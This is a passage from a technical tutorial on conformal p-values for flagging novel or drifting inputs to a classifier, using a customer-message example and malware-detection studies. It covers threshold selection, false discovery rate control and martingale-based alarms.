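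The highest p-value, 0.60, makes that clear. It is also never below the p-value for the true class, so while nothing changes, at most 5% of messages can have a highest p-value of 0.05 or less. But it is not uniformly distributed, and its average on an ordinary day exceeds 0.5 by an amount that depends on how much the classes overlap, so the shop has to measure this baseline on labelled messages. The highest p-value also hides the classifier's mistakes, because a message it misclassifies can still fit its true class well.

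A message's three p-values show which classes it resembles, but their daily averages can mislead because they also depend on the mix of classes. If each message fits only its own class, the average p-value for delivery is half of delivery's share of the traffic. When that share drops from 50% to 30%, the average drops from 0.25 to 0.15, even though the messages within each class haven't changed. Grouping messages by predicted class largely removes this effect. Storing all three values takes only 3,000 numbers a day, and the shop can compute credibility and the highest p-value from them later.

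A delivery message that has come to look exactly like billing does not stand out in any of these records, because its p-value for billing, its credibility and its highest p-value are all high.

### Four ways to split the labelled data

Every example held back for the reference set leaves less for training. Barbero and colleagues compare four ways to handle this.

The transductive evaluator, used in the original Transcend, removes one training example, retrains the classifier on the rest and scores the removed example. It repeats this for every example, then trains a final classifier on all of them to score new inputs. The approximate version removes a tenth of the examples at a time, in ten rounds. It assumes that removing a batch moves the decision boundary about as little as removing one example would. This is more plausible for simple linear classifiers than for ones that change a lot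 when their training data changes slightly.

The inductive evaluator splits the data once, trains on one part and uses the other as the reference set, as the shop does. The cross-conformal evaluator makes ten such splits and keeps all ten classifiers, each with its own reference set. Each new input then gets ten p-values and ten decisions, and the evaluator follows the majority.

| Evaluator | Trainings for the reference scores | Examples that serve as reference | Reported computing time |
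|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive | One per example | All | 1.9 CPU years (estimate) |
| Approximate transductive | 10 | All | 46.1 CPU hours |
| Inductive | 1 | One held-out part | 11.5 CPU hours |
| Cross-conformal | 10 | All, in ten separate sets | About 36 CPU hours |

These figures are for Android malware, where one training run took about 10 minutes. At that rate, 1.9 years is enough time for about 100,000 runs. Ten runs take less than two hours, so most of the time in the other rows must go to other steps, such as the search for cut-offs. The ten parts of the cross-conformal evaluator can run in parallel, and it then takes the same time as the inductive one.

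Barbero and colleagues measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, on the predictions that each evaluator accepted. Over 48 months, the score was 0.95 for the cross-conformal evaluator, 0.83 for the approximate transductive and 0.76 for the inductive. The inductive result depends on a single split, which may be lucky or unlucky. Computing needs limited the full transductive version to a tenth of the training data for Windows malware. In that test, the full version and the approximation both scored 0.97, the inductive evaluator 0.94 and the cross-conformal one 1.00, so the extra computing gained little.

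In a later, less encouraging test, *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) compared the share of rejected inputs with the change in accuracy over two-month windows. The average rank correlation was 0.23 for the inductive evaluator and −0.08 for the cross-conformal one, where 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means none. A rising rejection rate was therefore at best a weak sign of falling accuracy in those data.

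The inductive split is also better for following p-values over time, because it gives one p-value per class, with a known distribution. The cross-conformal evaluator gives ten per class, and their average isn't uniform even when nothing changes, since averaging pulls the values towards 0.5. Bates and colleagues also use a single split, because it takes the least computation and because their stronger guarantees need independent data.

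### How large the reference set must be

Without random tie-breaking, a p-value computed from n reference examples cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), so a cut-off of 0.001 requires at least 999 examples. If the shop ranks messages within each class, it needs 999 for every class. Returns make up 10% of its messages, so it would have to label about 9,990 random messages to find 999 returns, which would take about 125 days at 80 labels a day.

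A small reference set also makes the cut-off less accurate. For a fixed reference set, the true share of unchanged messages with p-values at or below t varies around t with a standard deviation of roughly

√(t(1 − t)/(n + 2)).

At a cut-off of t = 0.05, the share of ordinary examples with p-values below the cut-off varies between reference sets, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for sets of 1,000 examples and 2.2 points for sets of 100. A shop with 100 returns in its reference set may therefore find that 3% or 7% of ordinary returns have p-values below the cut-off, month after month, instead of the expected 5%.

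If a class is too rare for this, the shop can rank its messages against the whole reference set. By default, PROM holds back 10% of the training data, up to 1,000 examples. A large reference set doesn't help if it is unrepresentative. Barbero and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver, a malware detector that compares each app with a small buffer of earlier ones. In every test period, it rejected more correct predictions than it kept. They suggest the buffer didn't represent the wider population of apps.

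### Checking a score before deployment

The shop can compare the p-values of right and wrong predictions on labelled messages. If wrong predictions have clearly lower p-values, a cut-off can separate them from the right ones. Barbero and colleagues plot this comparison for each class and call the plot an alpha assessment. Jordaney introduced the term for a plot of each example's p-values for every class, and used a separate "decision assessment" to compare right and wrong predictions.

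In Jordaney's test of Drebin, an Android malware classifier, average credibility was about 0.5 for correct predictions and below 0.2 for wrong ones. Malicious and benign apps had looked too mixed to separate on a two-dimensional map of the same data, because such a map doesn't reflect how the classifier uses the features.

BotFinder, which sorts the network traffic of infected computers by malware family, did worse. It recognised 89% of samples from the Banbra family and never mistook one for Bifrose, but their p-values for Bifrose were nearly as high as for Banbra. Jordaney took this overlap as a sign that the results would not last. When five more families were added to the data, the share of Banbra samples recognised fell to 31%. However, none of the lost samples went to Bifrose, and 39 of the 98 went to Hupigon, one of the added families. The overlap was a correct sign that the classifier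 was fragile, but did not show where the errors would occur.

An alpha assessment can also point to the wrong score, because it covers only known classes. In the two-number example, billing messages that the classifier mislabels as delivery lie just across the boundary. Their p-values for delivery average 0.06 with the boundary distance and 0.20 with the centre distance. The boundary distance therefore separates right from wrong predictions better, although it misses both kinds of recall message.

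The shop can test whether the score would detect a new class by treating a known class as new. It removes all returns messages from the training and reference data, retrains the classifier on delivery and billing, and computes p-values for the removed messages. If most of these p-values are at or below 0.05, the score would have detected returns as a new topic. The shop then repeats the procedure for delivery and for billing. Jordaney's test with the Tracur family did this for a single class.

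A good result for one new class may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues selected the internal features that best separated one set of unfamiliar images from ImageNet. This improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others. In another test, they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. The shop should therefore check its worst rehearsal result as well as the average, and avoid tuning the score to any one removed class.

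### Comparing each input with its neighbours

A message may be ordinary overall but strange for its context. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, give the example of bicycle rentals, which peak at around 8:00 and 18:00. A count that is normal at 8:00 may be very unusual at night. A localized conformal p-value accounts for this by giving more weight to reference examples with a similar context.

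The version in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) draws a random point near the new input's context and gives each reference example i a weight wᵢ that falls with its distance from that point. With w for the new input's own weight and u for a random number between 0 and 1,

p = (sum of wᵢ over reference scores ≥ s + u × w) / (sum of all wᵢ + w).

If all weights are equal, this is an ordinary p-value with a random element. The random point keeps the p-value valid for a finite reference set.

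For the shop, the context might be the device a customer uses. If customers switch from laptops to phones, ordinary p-values may fall because phone messages are shorter. Localized p-values should stay nearly uniform because they compare phone messages mainly with other phone messages. How close they stay to uniform depends on the weights. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) shows that their error for a given context equals that of the matching prediction set (the labels that conformal prediction would accept), so known bounds for one apply to the other.

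The drawback is a smaller effective reference set. If only 50 of the shop's 1,000 reference messages are close enough to count, the p-value is about as coarse as one from 50 examples. To reduce this problem, Wu and colleagues also use the new, unlabelled inputs to estimate which scores are normal in each context, with weights that allow for novelties among them. They then compute the same estimate for every reference example and rank the new input among all of them, so the p-value again moves in steps of 1/(n + 1). They prove that the resulting p-values are valid if the reference data and the new input are exchangeable. Their guarantee on the share of false discoveries also requires that the mix of contexts has not changed, so it would not hold after a switch from laptops to phones. They report, however, that the method tolerates some shifts in practice.

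A badly chosen context can hide a new class. If no reference example is close to the new input, every wᵢ is almost zero and p is almost equal to the random number u. A new class that lies far from all reference examples in the context variables would then get uniform p-values, as if it were ordinary. The shop should therefore localize by device, language or time of day, and leave the content of the message to the score.

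PROM also uses nearby examples, but with the opposite effect. It selects the half of the reference set nearest the new input and multiplies each selected example's score by a weight that shrinks with distance, but leaves the new input's score unchanged. For an input far from all examples, the reference scores shrink almost to zero and the p-value becomes very low. This could expose the recall message at (6, 0) even though the scores come from class probabilities. But the shrinking also lowers the p-values of ordinary inputs, so those p-values are no longer uniform when nothing has changed.

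## Deciding whether a single input fits

As soon as a message arrives, the shop can compare its p-value with a set threshold. If the p-value is lower, the shop sends the message to a member of staff instead of the team the classifier chose. Security papers call this rejection. Other responses don't need staff. For a website that looks for fake accounts, Barbero and colleagues suggest asking the owner of an account to solve a CAPTCHA if the verdict "fake" has a low p-value, and to prove their identity if it has a high one.

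### One threshold per class

A single threshold such as 0.05 is the same for every class, although a classifier may be far more reliable on some classes than on others. Jordaney and colleagues therefore gave Transcend a separate threshold for each predicted class.

Jordaney describes the threshold search for two classes. Transcend tries every pair of thresholds on a grid, using labelled reference data. For each pair, it counts the predictions it would keep and calculates the share that are correct. The analyst fixes one of these two figures, for example by stating how many inputs the team can inspect, and Transcend selects the pair that maximizes the other. The thresholds stay the same after deployment, so flagging a new input requires no new labels.

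TRANSCENDENT, the successor by Barbero and colleagues, treats this as a general optimisation problem of maximising one measure of performance on the kept predictions, subject to a limit on another measure. In their main tests, they maximised the F1 score of the kept predictions while rejecting less than 15% of inputs. Without the limit, the search could reach a near-perfect score by keeping only a few easy inputs.

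For their stream of apps, 15% meant about 20 rejections a day. For the shop it would mean 150 messages, almost twice the 80 that its staff can label, so the shop needs a limit of 8%. If the classifier makes most of its mistakes when it predicts returns, the search might settle on these thresholds:

| Predicted class | Messages a day | Threshold | Flags on an unchanged day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 500 | 0.04 | 20 |
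| Billing | 400 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Returns | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |

The last column assumes that the shop groups its reference messages by predicted class, which makes credibility uniform while nothing changes. A threshold of 0.40 then flags 40% of ordinary messages in that class. When the search chooses a threshold for accuracy, it therefore also sets the number of flags on an ordinary day.

A grid search becomes impractical with many classes. With 100 candidate values per class, three classes give a million combinations and ten classes give 10²⁰. TRANSCENDENT tries random combinations instead. In one comparison, 10,000 random trials and a grid of 1,317,520 combinations both reached an F1 score of 0.99. However, the predictions kept by the random search included 3,259 errors, compared with 2,187 for the grid search.

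Both searches learn only from mistakes on known classes. If the classifier is right on 97% of the shop's 1,000 reference messages, it makes about 30 mistakes, which is little evidence for setting three thresholds. The reference set also contains no messages from a new class, so thresholds that separate right from wrong predictions may be poor at catching a new topic.

### Drebin and Marvin

Jordaney chose thresholds that gave an F1 score of at least 0.99 on the reference data while keeping at least 76% of predictions, then tested them on the 9,000 Android apps described earlier, half of them malicious. These apps came from a collection called Marvin, while the classifier, Drebin, was trained on a separate collection also called Drebin.

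| Outcome | Malicious apps | Benign apps |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and classified correctly | 1,610 | 4,257 |
| Kept and misclassified | 504 | 2 |
| Set aside, classifier wrong | 2,386 | 0 |
| Set aside, classifier right | 0 | 241 |

Recall for malware, the share of malicious apps that the classifier recognises, rose from 0.36 before the thresholds were applied to 0.76 among the kept apps. The classifier recognised the same 1,610 malicious apps in both cases, and recall rose because the thresholds removed 2,386 misses from the calculation. The thresholds help by identifying which decisions to recheck, since the classifier was wrong on 91% of the apps set aside. Among the kept apps, 504 malicious ones were still classified as benign.

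Precision for the benign class, the share of benign predictions that are right, rose from 0.61 to 0.89. Jordaney's text attributes these figures to the malicious class, but the precision calculated from the counts for that class is almost 1 both before and after.

The thresholds kept only 71% of the Marvin apps, although they were required to keep at least 76% of the reference data. Drift had pushed more p-values below the thresholds, so a limit on the share of inputs flagged holds only while the data distribution stays the same.

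Jordaney also tried simpler thresholds, based on the p-values of correctly recognised samples. With the threshold at the first quartile of those p-values, the classifier recognised 90% of the malicious apps that were kept and would have recognised none of those discarded. Raising the threshold to the median cut the share of malicious apps kept from 40% to 9%. Recall on the kept malicious apps still fell slightly, to 87%, because the stricter threshold also discarded apps that the classifier would have recognised. Thresholds on the classifier's probabilities worked less well. At the first quartile, recall on the kept malicious apps was 67%, and the classifier would have recognised 32% of the discarded ones.

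Finally, Jordaney added the 2,627 set-aside apps, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrained the classifier. On a fresh batch of 9,000 Marvin apps, it detected 94% of the malware but misclassified 87 benign apps.

### Five years of Android apps

Barbero and colleagues object that this test made drift too easy to detect. Drebin and Marvin are separate collections, so some of the difference between them may come from how their makers gathered the apps. Barbero and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It was 696.66 between the training and test malware in Jordaney's experiment, and averaged 189.55 in Barbero's own data, which came from a single source.

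Their data consist of 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from January 2014 to December 2018. They trained Drebin's classifier on the apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on the remaining four years. The table shows the area under the F1 curve over those 48 months, scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1. The rows are three of the data-splitting methods compared earlier.

| Evaluator | P-values: all predictions | P-values: kept | Probabilities: all predictions | Probabilities: kept |
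|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate transductive | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.456 | 0.531 |
| Inductive | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.405 | 0.388 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.455 | 0.532 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. With p-value thresholds, the first two evaluators kept the F1 score above 0.8 for two years. Probability thresholds helped little, and with the inductive split they lowered the score. The predictions they rejected scored between 0.41 and 0.43, not much worse than the full set. Adding a confidence threshold to the credibility threshold raised the inductive evaluator's score from 0.762 to 0.887 but hardly changed the other two evaluators' scores.

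For the approximate transductive and inductive evaluators, the rejected predictions had an F1 score of 0 in every month. This shows only that the classifier recognised none of the rejected malware, because F1 doesn't count benign apps that were classified correctly. It doesn't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app. The F1 score would also be 0 for the apps that Jordaney set aside, although the classifier was right about 241 of them.

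The share of rejected apps started near the 15% limit and rose slowly each year, and rejections averaged 26 apps a day. Rejections of malicious apps increased as the classifier's performance fell, while rejections of benign apps stayed fairly stable. This suggests that most of the change was in the malware, but it doesn't show whether the change came from new families or altered old ones.

An organisation that cannot handle more rejections can reverse the optimisation, minimising rejections while requiring a minimum F1 score. When Barbero and colleagues did this with a minimum of 0.8 on the reference data, the rejection rate stayed below 10% throughout, but the F1 score of the kept predictions fell over time.

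The advantage of p-values over probabilities depends on how much the data change. On malicious PDF files from a five-week period, whose features changed little, probability thresholds worked much better than they had on Android apps. P-values still did better, and for most of the test they rejected almost only wrong predictions. In the test on Windows malware from 2017, a large group of drifting samples arrived in the sixth month. Rejections by p-value increased correspondingly, and errors among the kept predictions did not rise, whereas the probability thresholds did not handle the drift adequately.

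### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These results come from old malware and a simple classifier, so newer tests are more useful for choosing a method today. The closest to a replication is Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro's comparison of confidence scores, in which rejection helped all four conformal set-ups. That comparison is not fully independent, because Cavallaro also worked on Transcend and TRANSCENDENT.

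*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* reports a weak link between rejection rates and accuracy. This result is less favourable, but it doesn't directly contradict these findings, since a rule can pick out the right files within a month and still be a poor guide to how one month compares with another.

*DRMD* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to classify malware and reject doubtful samples. On the TRANSCENDENT apps, with Drebin's features and no rejection, it scored 58 out of 100 over time and the best competing method scored about 53, so newer methods still lose performance on these data. With rejection, it beat its competitors by an average of 14.5 points across all the data sets, but the spread around that average was 12.9 points, nearly as large as the gain.

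Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan to use TRANSCENDENT-style rejection on 540,000 Windows files from the last 12 weeks of a 64-week collection. They have published the protocol but no results, and most choices are to be fixed before testing. One of their measures is flag precision, the share of rejected files that the classifier got wrong, which depends heavily on how common misclassified files are.

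### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 daily messages are about the kettle recall, and all of them have p-values near zero. With a threshold of 0.05, the shop flags all 20. It also flags 5% of the 980 ordinary messages, which is 49. Only 20 of the 69 flags, or 29%, are about the new topic.

In general, if a share s of the inputs are novel, a share h of those have p-values below the threshold t, and the p-values of all other inputs are uniform, then

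share of flags that are novel = s × h / (s × h + (1 − s) × t).

If only half of the recall messages fall below the threshold, the share drops to 17%. With only three recall messages a day, the share is less than 6% even if the shop flags all three. A threshold of 0.01 raises the share from 29% to 67% if all 20 recall messages still fall below it.

A list of flags can be useful even if most of them are false. The 69 flagged messages include 20 about the recall, while 69 messages read at random would include one or two. But a flag is weak evidence about any single message. A p-value shows how often an ordinary message would look at least this strange. The probability that a flagged message is ordinary also depends on how many ordinary messages there are. Barbero and colleagues confuse these two probabilities when they interpret low credibility as a high probability that an input is drifting.

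The same arithmetic applies to the Marvin result. Half of the test apps were malicious, and the thresholds set aside 53% of the malicious apps and 5.4% of the benign ones. Alharbi and Syed plan to repeat part of their own evaluation with about one malicious file for every 55 benign ones, which is closer to the ratio companies see on their computers. At that ratio, 1,000 apps would include about 18 malicious ones. At Jordaney's rates, the thresholds would set aside about 9 of these and 53 benign apps, so the classifier would be wrong on about 15% of the apps set aside instead of 91%.

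### Controlling the share of false flags

The shop could lower its threshold until it flags few ordinary messages, but the right level depends on how many novel messages arrive, which it doesn't know. Bates and colleagues solve this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a method from 1995 that sets the threshold from the day's p-values. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. To keep this rate at or below a level α for m messages, the shop takes three steps:

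1. Sort the m p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k messages with the lowest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

At a threshold t, the shop should expect at most mt false flags. If it flags k messages in total, the false share is at most about mt/k, which stays within α if t is at most αk/m.

The 20 recall messages are each stranger than all 1,000 reference messages, so their p-values are 1/1001. On average, about two ordinary messages also have p-values of 2/1001 or less, bringing the total to 22. With α = 0.1, the limit for k = 22 is 0.0022, just above 2/1001. The next possible p-value, 3/1001, is too high for k = 23. The shop therefore flags 22 messages, 20 of them about the recall, instead of the 69 it flags with a threshold of 0.05.

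#### How many reference messages this takes

For 20 discoveries in 1,000 tests, the 20th lowest p-value must be at most 0.1 × 20/1000 = 0.002. Since p-values cannot fall below 1/(n + 1) without random tie-breaking, the shop needs

n ≥ m/(αk) − 1 = 1000/(0.1 × 20) − 1 = 499,

or about 500 reference messages. With only 100, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01, and the procedure flags nothing unless 100 messages share that value. The 20 recall messages and about 10 ordinary ones would share it, so the shop would get no flags at all, however strange the recall messages were.

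For a recall that brings three messages a day, the shop would need about 3,300 reference messages. Running the procedure weekly instead of daily doesn't reduce this number, because it depends on k/m, the share of messages flagged, which stays the same when k and m both grow sevenfold.

#### Why shared reference data do not spoil the guarantee

The day's p-values are correlated because they share one reference set. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence invalidates some standard ways of combining p-values, but not the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

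Their proof relies on a property called positive regression dependence on a subset. Roughly, learning that one ordinary message has a higher p-value does not make the other p-values less likely to be high. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure works under this condition. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values satisfy it when the ordinary inputs are independent of one another and of the reference data.

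To see why the condition is enough, let R be the number of flags. An ordinary message with p-value p adds 1/R to the false share if the procedure flags it, and nothing otherwise. Because the probability that p ≤ αk/m is at most αk/m, the message's expected contribution is at most

(α/m) × [sum over k of P(R = k, given p ≤ αk/m)].

If the condition after "given" were the same for every k, the sum could not exceed 1, because R has only one value. But the condition loosens as k grows, allowing higher values of p. Under positive dependence, a higher p goes with higher p-values for the other messages, and so with fewer flags. Loosening the condition makes large values of R less likely, so the sum still cannot exceed 1. Each ordinary message therefore contributes at most α/m, and the shop's 980 ordinary messages together contribute at most 980 × 0.1/1000 = 0.098.

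When much of the traffic is novel, this bound leaves room for more flags. Storey's correction estimates the share of ordinary messages from the high p-values, which few novel messages have. With a cut-off λ, the estimate is

(1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)).

If half of the 1,000 messages are about the recall, about 250 of the p-values exceed 0.5. The estimate is then 251/500, or about 0.5, so the shop can run the procedure at a level of 0.2 and still keep the false discovery rate at 0.1. If only 20 of the messages are about the recall, the correction makes almost no difference. Bates and colleagues prove that the correction works with conformal p-values, although it can fail under positive dependence in general.

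#### An average over reference sets

This guarantee, like the uniformity of the p-values, holds only on average over reference sets, so an unlucky set could make the false share too high day after day. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of reference sets, whatever the threshold. The adjustment reduces sensitivity. With 1,000 reference messages, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the lowest possible value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

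For the shop, an adjusted p-value of 0.0046 meets the limit αk/m only if k is at least 46, so the 20 recall messages would produce no flags. The shop would need about 2,300 reference messages to bring the lowest possible p-value back down to 0.002.

### Bounds for the day at hand

Even with a typical reference set, the share of flags that are false on a particular day can be well above its average. Suppose the shop flags messages with p-values of 2/1001 or less. It then falsely flags any ordinary message that ranks as stranger than the second-strangest reference message. If we rank the day's 980 ordinary messages together with the 1,000 reference messages, starting with the strangest, each next message is about equally likely to come from either group. The number of false flags therefore averages about two, but there is about a 31% chance of three or more. If there are three, 3 of 23 flags,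 or 13%, are false.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the actual false share, which they call the false discovery proportion. Their bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, for all thresholds at once, so the shop may choose its threshold after seeing the p-values. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't allow this, because the analyst must fix α in advance.

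The bound uses the fact that the p-values of ordinary inputs behave the same way for any kind of data, since they depend only on ranks. A computer can therefore imitate an unchanged day by drawing 2,000 random numbers, treating half as reference scores and ranking the other half against them. In each of many such simulations, Song and colleagues compare the share of p-values at or below t with t itself, divide the excess by √(t(1 − t)), and record the largest result over a range of thresholds. Let c be the value that this maximum exceeds in only 10% of the simulations. With a probability of at least 90%, the number of false flags is then at most

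m × (t + c√(t(1 − t)))

for every t in the range. Dividing by the number of flags gives the bound on the false share. Two refinements tighten it. One estimates how many of the inputs can be ordinary at all. The other uses the fact that a higher threshold cannot add more false flags than it adds flags.

In a test with 1,000 reference inputs and 1,000 new ones, the same numbers as the shop has, but with 10% outliers, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. In another test, a simulated analyst kept raising α until the procedure selected at least 5% of the inputs. The final α understated the false share, but the new bound still covered it.

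The shop would learn little about a topic with a 2% share from the preferred version of the bound. This version is simulated for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, and any lower threshold gets the bound at 0.01. That bound allows for about 10 false flags, nearly half of the shop's 22, plus a margin. Starting the range lower would tighten the bound at low thresholds but loosen it at moderate ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that bounds for all thresholds can be too cautious at any one of them, including the one the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects.

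### A flag does not name the change

All of these guarantees define a false flag as one on an input that comes from the same distribution as the reference data. If the known classes drift, no new message comes from that distribution, so every flag counts as a true discovery. In the model of drift used earlier, if every message's score rises by d = 1, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with α = 0.1 would flag about 80 messages a day, though the number would vary a good deal with the reference set. None of these messages would belong to a new class, but a recall that brought 72 messages a day would also produce about 80 flags.

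Conformal prediction assumes that old and new data are exchangeable and that every input belongs to a class from training. Barbero and colleagues attribute rejection to violations of these assumptions. Drift violates the first, and a novel class violates both. A low p-value is evidence against either assumption, but an ordinary message can also have one by chance or, if the shop uses credibility, because the classifier mislabelled it. Staff who open a flagged message therefore know that it fitted poorly, but not which of these was the cause.

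## Raising an alarm from a stream of p-values

To decide whether the stream has changed, the shop has to combine the p-values of many messages, and keep doing so for months without accumulating false alarms. Suppose it tested the p-values for uniformity once a day and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the daily results were independent, the risk of at least one false alarm within 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A test martingale, the wealth of a gambler who bets that something has changed, can keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, however long the monitor runs.

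### Betting on each p-value

The gambler starts with wealth 1. Before a message arrives, the gambler picks a number e from −1, 0 and 1. Once the shop has computed the message's p-value, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

1 + e(p − 0.5).

With e = −1, the factor is 1.5 − p, so the gambler gains when the p-value is below 0.5. With e = 1, the gambler gains when the p-value is above 0.5, and e = 0 means no bet. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses these three bets. While nothing changes, each new p-value is uniform whatever the earlier ones were, so the factor averages 1 for every e. The gambler therefore cannot expect to gain, as long as they choose e before seeing the p-value.

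Here are ten messages with e = −1 throughout. The low p-values start with the fourth.

| Message | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 2.32 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 4.73 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.24 | 5.87 |

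The shop raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/a, where a is the false-alarm risk it accepts. For a = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the ten messages here were not enough to raise an alarm. Each message multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching 20 takes at least eight messages.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, justifies this threshold. While nothing changes, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a. To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. The game is still fair, so the expected wealth after any number of messages is 1. If the probability of having reached 20 by then were above 5%, those cases alone would add more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expectation, and the other cases could not offset this because the wealth is never negative. The argument holds for any number of messages, so the shop can check the wealth after every message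 and never has to set an end date. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same bound for any bets that never pay more for a higher p-value and whose factors average at most 1 over uniform p-values.

The gambler doesn't know in advance whether the p-values will fall or rise, so Vovk and colleagues use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which divides the initial wealth equally among three accounts, one for each value of e. Before each message, the gambler moves 1% of each account into a pool and divides the pool equally among the three. The gambler then bets each account on its own e, and the total is the gambler's wealth. Money builds up in whichever account has been winning, and the pool keeps some money in the others in case the direction changes. On the ten p-values above, the jumper's wealth dips to 0.90 after four messages and ends at 2.28. The gambler who bet on low p-values from the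 start ends with 5.87, so not knowing the direction loses more than half of the gain.

*Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*, from the documentation of the open-source Python library MAPIE, describes a jumper martingale and a second strategy that estimates the distribution of the p-values as they arrive. The second strategy reacts to more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period.

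### One alarm for both kinds of change

In the earlier example with equal averages, a drift of d = 0.5 and a novel class with 27.6% of the traffic both lower the average p-value to 0.3618. The bet e = −1 then has the same expected factor for both:

1 + 0.5 − 0.3618 = 1.138.

This is inevitable, because the expected factor depends only on the average p-value. The typical pace differs slightly, because gains and losses compound, so wealth grows with the average logarithm of the factor. That average is 0.095 for the drift and 0.079 for the novel class, so the wealth takes about 31 messages to reach 20 under the drift and 38 under the novel class. The shop can't use this difference to tell the two apart, because a slightly weaker drift would also take 38 messages. The alarm shows that something has changed, but not what kind of change it is. It may even be a harmless covariate shift, which *WATCH*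 (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to tolerate by weighting the reference data.

A bet on very small p-values has a higher expected factor with the novel class than under the drift. Let the factor be 1.99 if p is at most 0.01 and 0.99 otherwise. The bet is fair because the factor averages 0.01 × 1.99 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 1 for uniform p-values. The share of p-values at or below 0.01 is 3.4% under the drift and 28.4% with the novel class, which gives expected factors of 1.024 and 1.274.

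The bet on very small p-values also detects smaller topics. If 2% of the messages are about the kettle recall, the average p-value falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. Betting on the average with the best possible stake, e = −0.12, would take about 5,000 messages to reach 20, while the bet on very small p-values takes about 280. Both figures assume that ordinary messages have exactly uniform p-values.

This sensitivity makes such bets slow to notice ordinary drift. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, compared several bets on simulated data whose mean shifts at message 100. They set the thresholds so that 5% of runs raised an alarm before the shift, and used the distance to the nearest training examples as the score. When the mean shifted by one standard deviation, a simple bet on p-values below 0.5 raised the alarm after 34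 messages on average, while a bet that pays most for p-values near zero took 193. For a shift of two standard deviations, the delays were 7 and 17. They call the second bet the worst of those they tried, but every test moved all the scores together, and none included a small group of very strange inputs, which that bet is better suited to detect.

### How new inputs hide the change

The argument that the game is fair assumed that each p-value is uniform whatever the earlier ones were. This holds if the shop adds every message to the reference set after ranking it, as Vovk and colleagues require. But after a change, the shop also adds messages of the new kind, so later messages of that kind look less strange. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

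Suppose the reference set holds n messages when the change occurs and m more have joined since. A share m/(n + m) of the set then comes from after the change, and compared with those messages a new one is perfectly ordinary. For both changes in the example, the average p-value is therefore

0.5 − 0.138 × n/(n + m).

If the change comes at launch, with n = 1,000, the average p-value rises from 0.362 to 0.431 after one day and to 0.486 after nine. The expected factor of the bet on the average falls from 1.138 to 1.069 in the first day. The bet on very small p-values weakens more, because recall messages soon fill the top 1% of the reference set and are then ranked against one another, so fewer of them get the lowest p-values. With the novel class, its expected factor falls from 1.274 to 1.010 in one day.

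After 30 quiet days the reference set has 31,000 messages, so one more day of changed traffic hardly dilutes it. Contamination is mainly a danger when the traffic changes soon after launch.

This also happens with real data. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then gave them red ones. With one of their scores, in one of three runs, the wealth stopped growing about 900 red wines after the switch, as red wines stopped looking unusual. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports 50 runs with a label shift that reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of the martingales detected the shift, even when unchanged data came first.

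### A fixed reference set with a penalty

Keeping the reference set fixed would solve this, but the game would no longer be fair. With 1,000 reference messages, the average p-value on unchanged traffic may well stay at 0.491 instead of 0.5. A gambler who settles on e = −0.11 then gains about 0.05% per message and reaches 20 after about 6,000 messages, so the shop would get a false alarm within a week. Shaer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this version raises too many false alarms, especially with small reference sets.

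Their conditional conformal martingale charges for every bet. The factor becomes

1 + e(p − 0.5) − |e| × ε,

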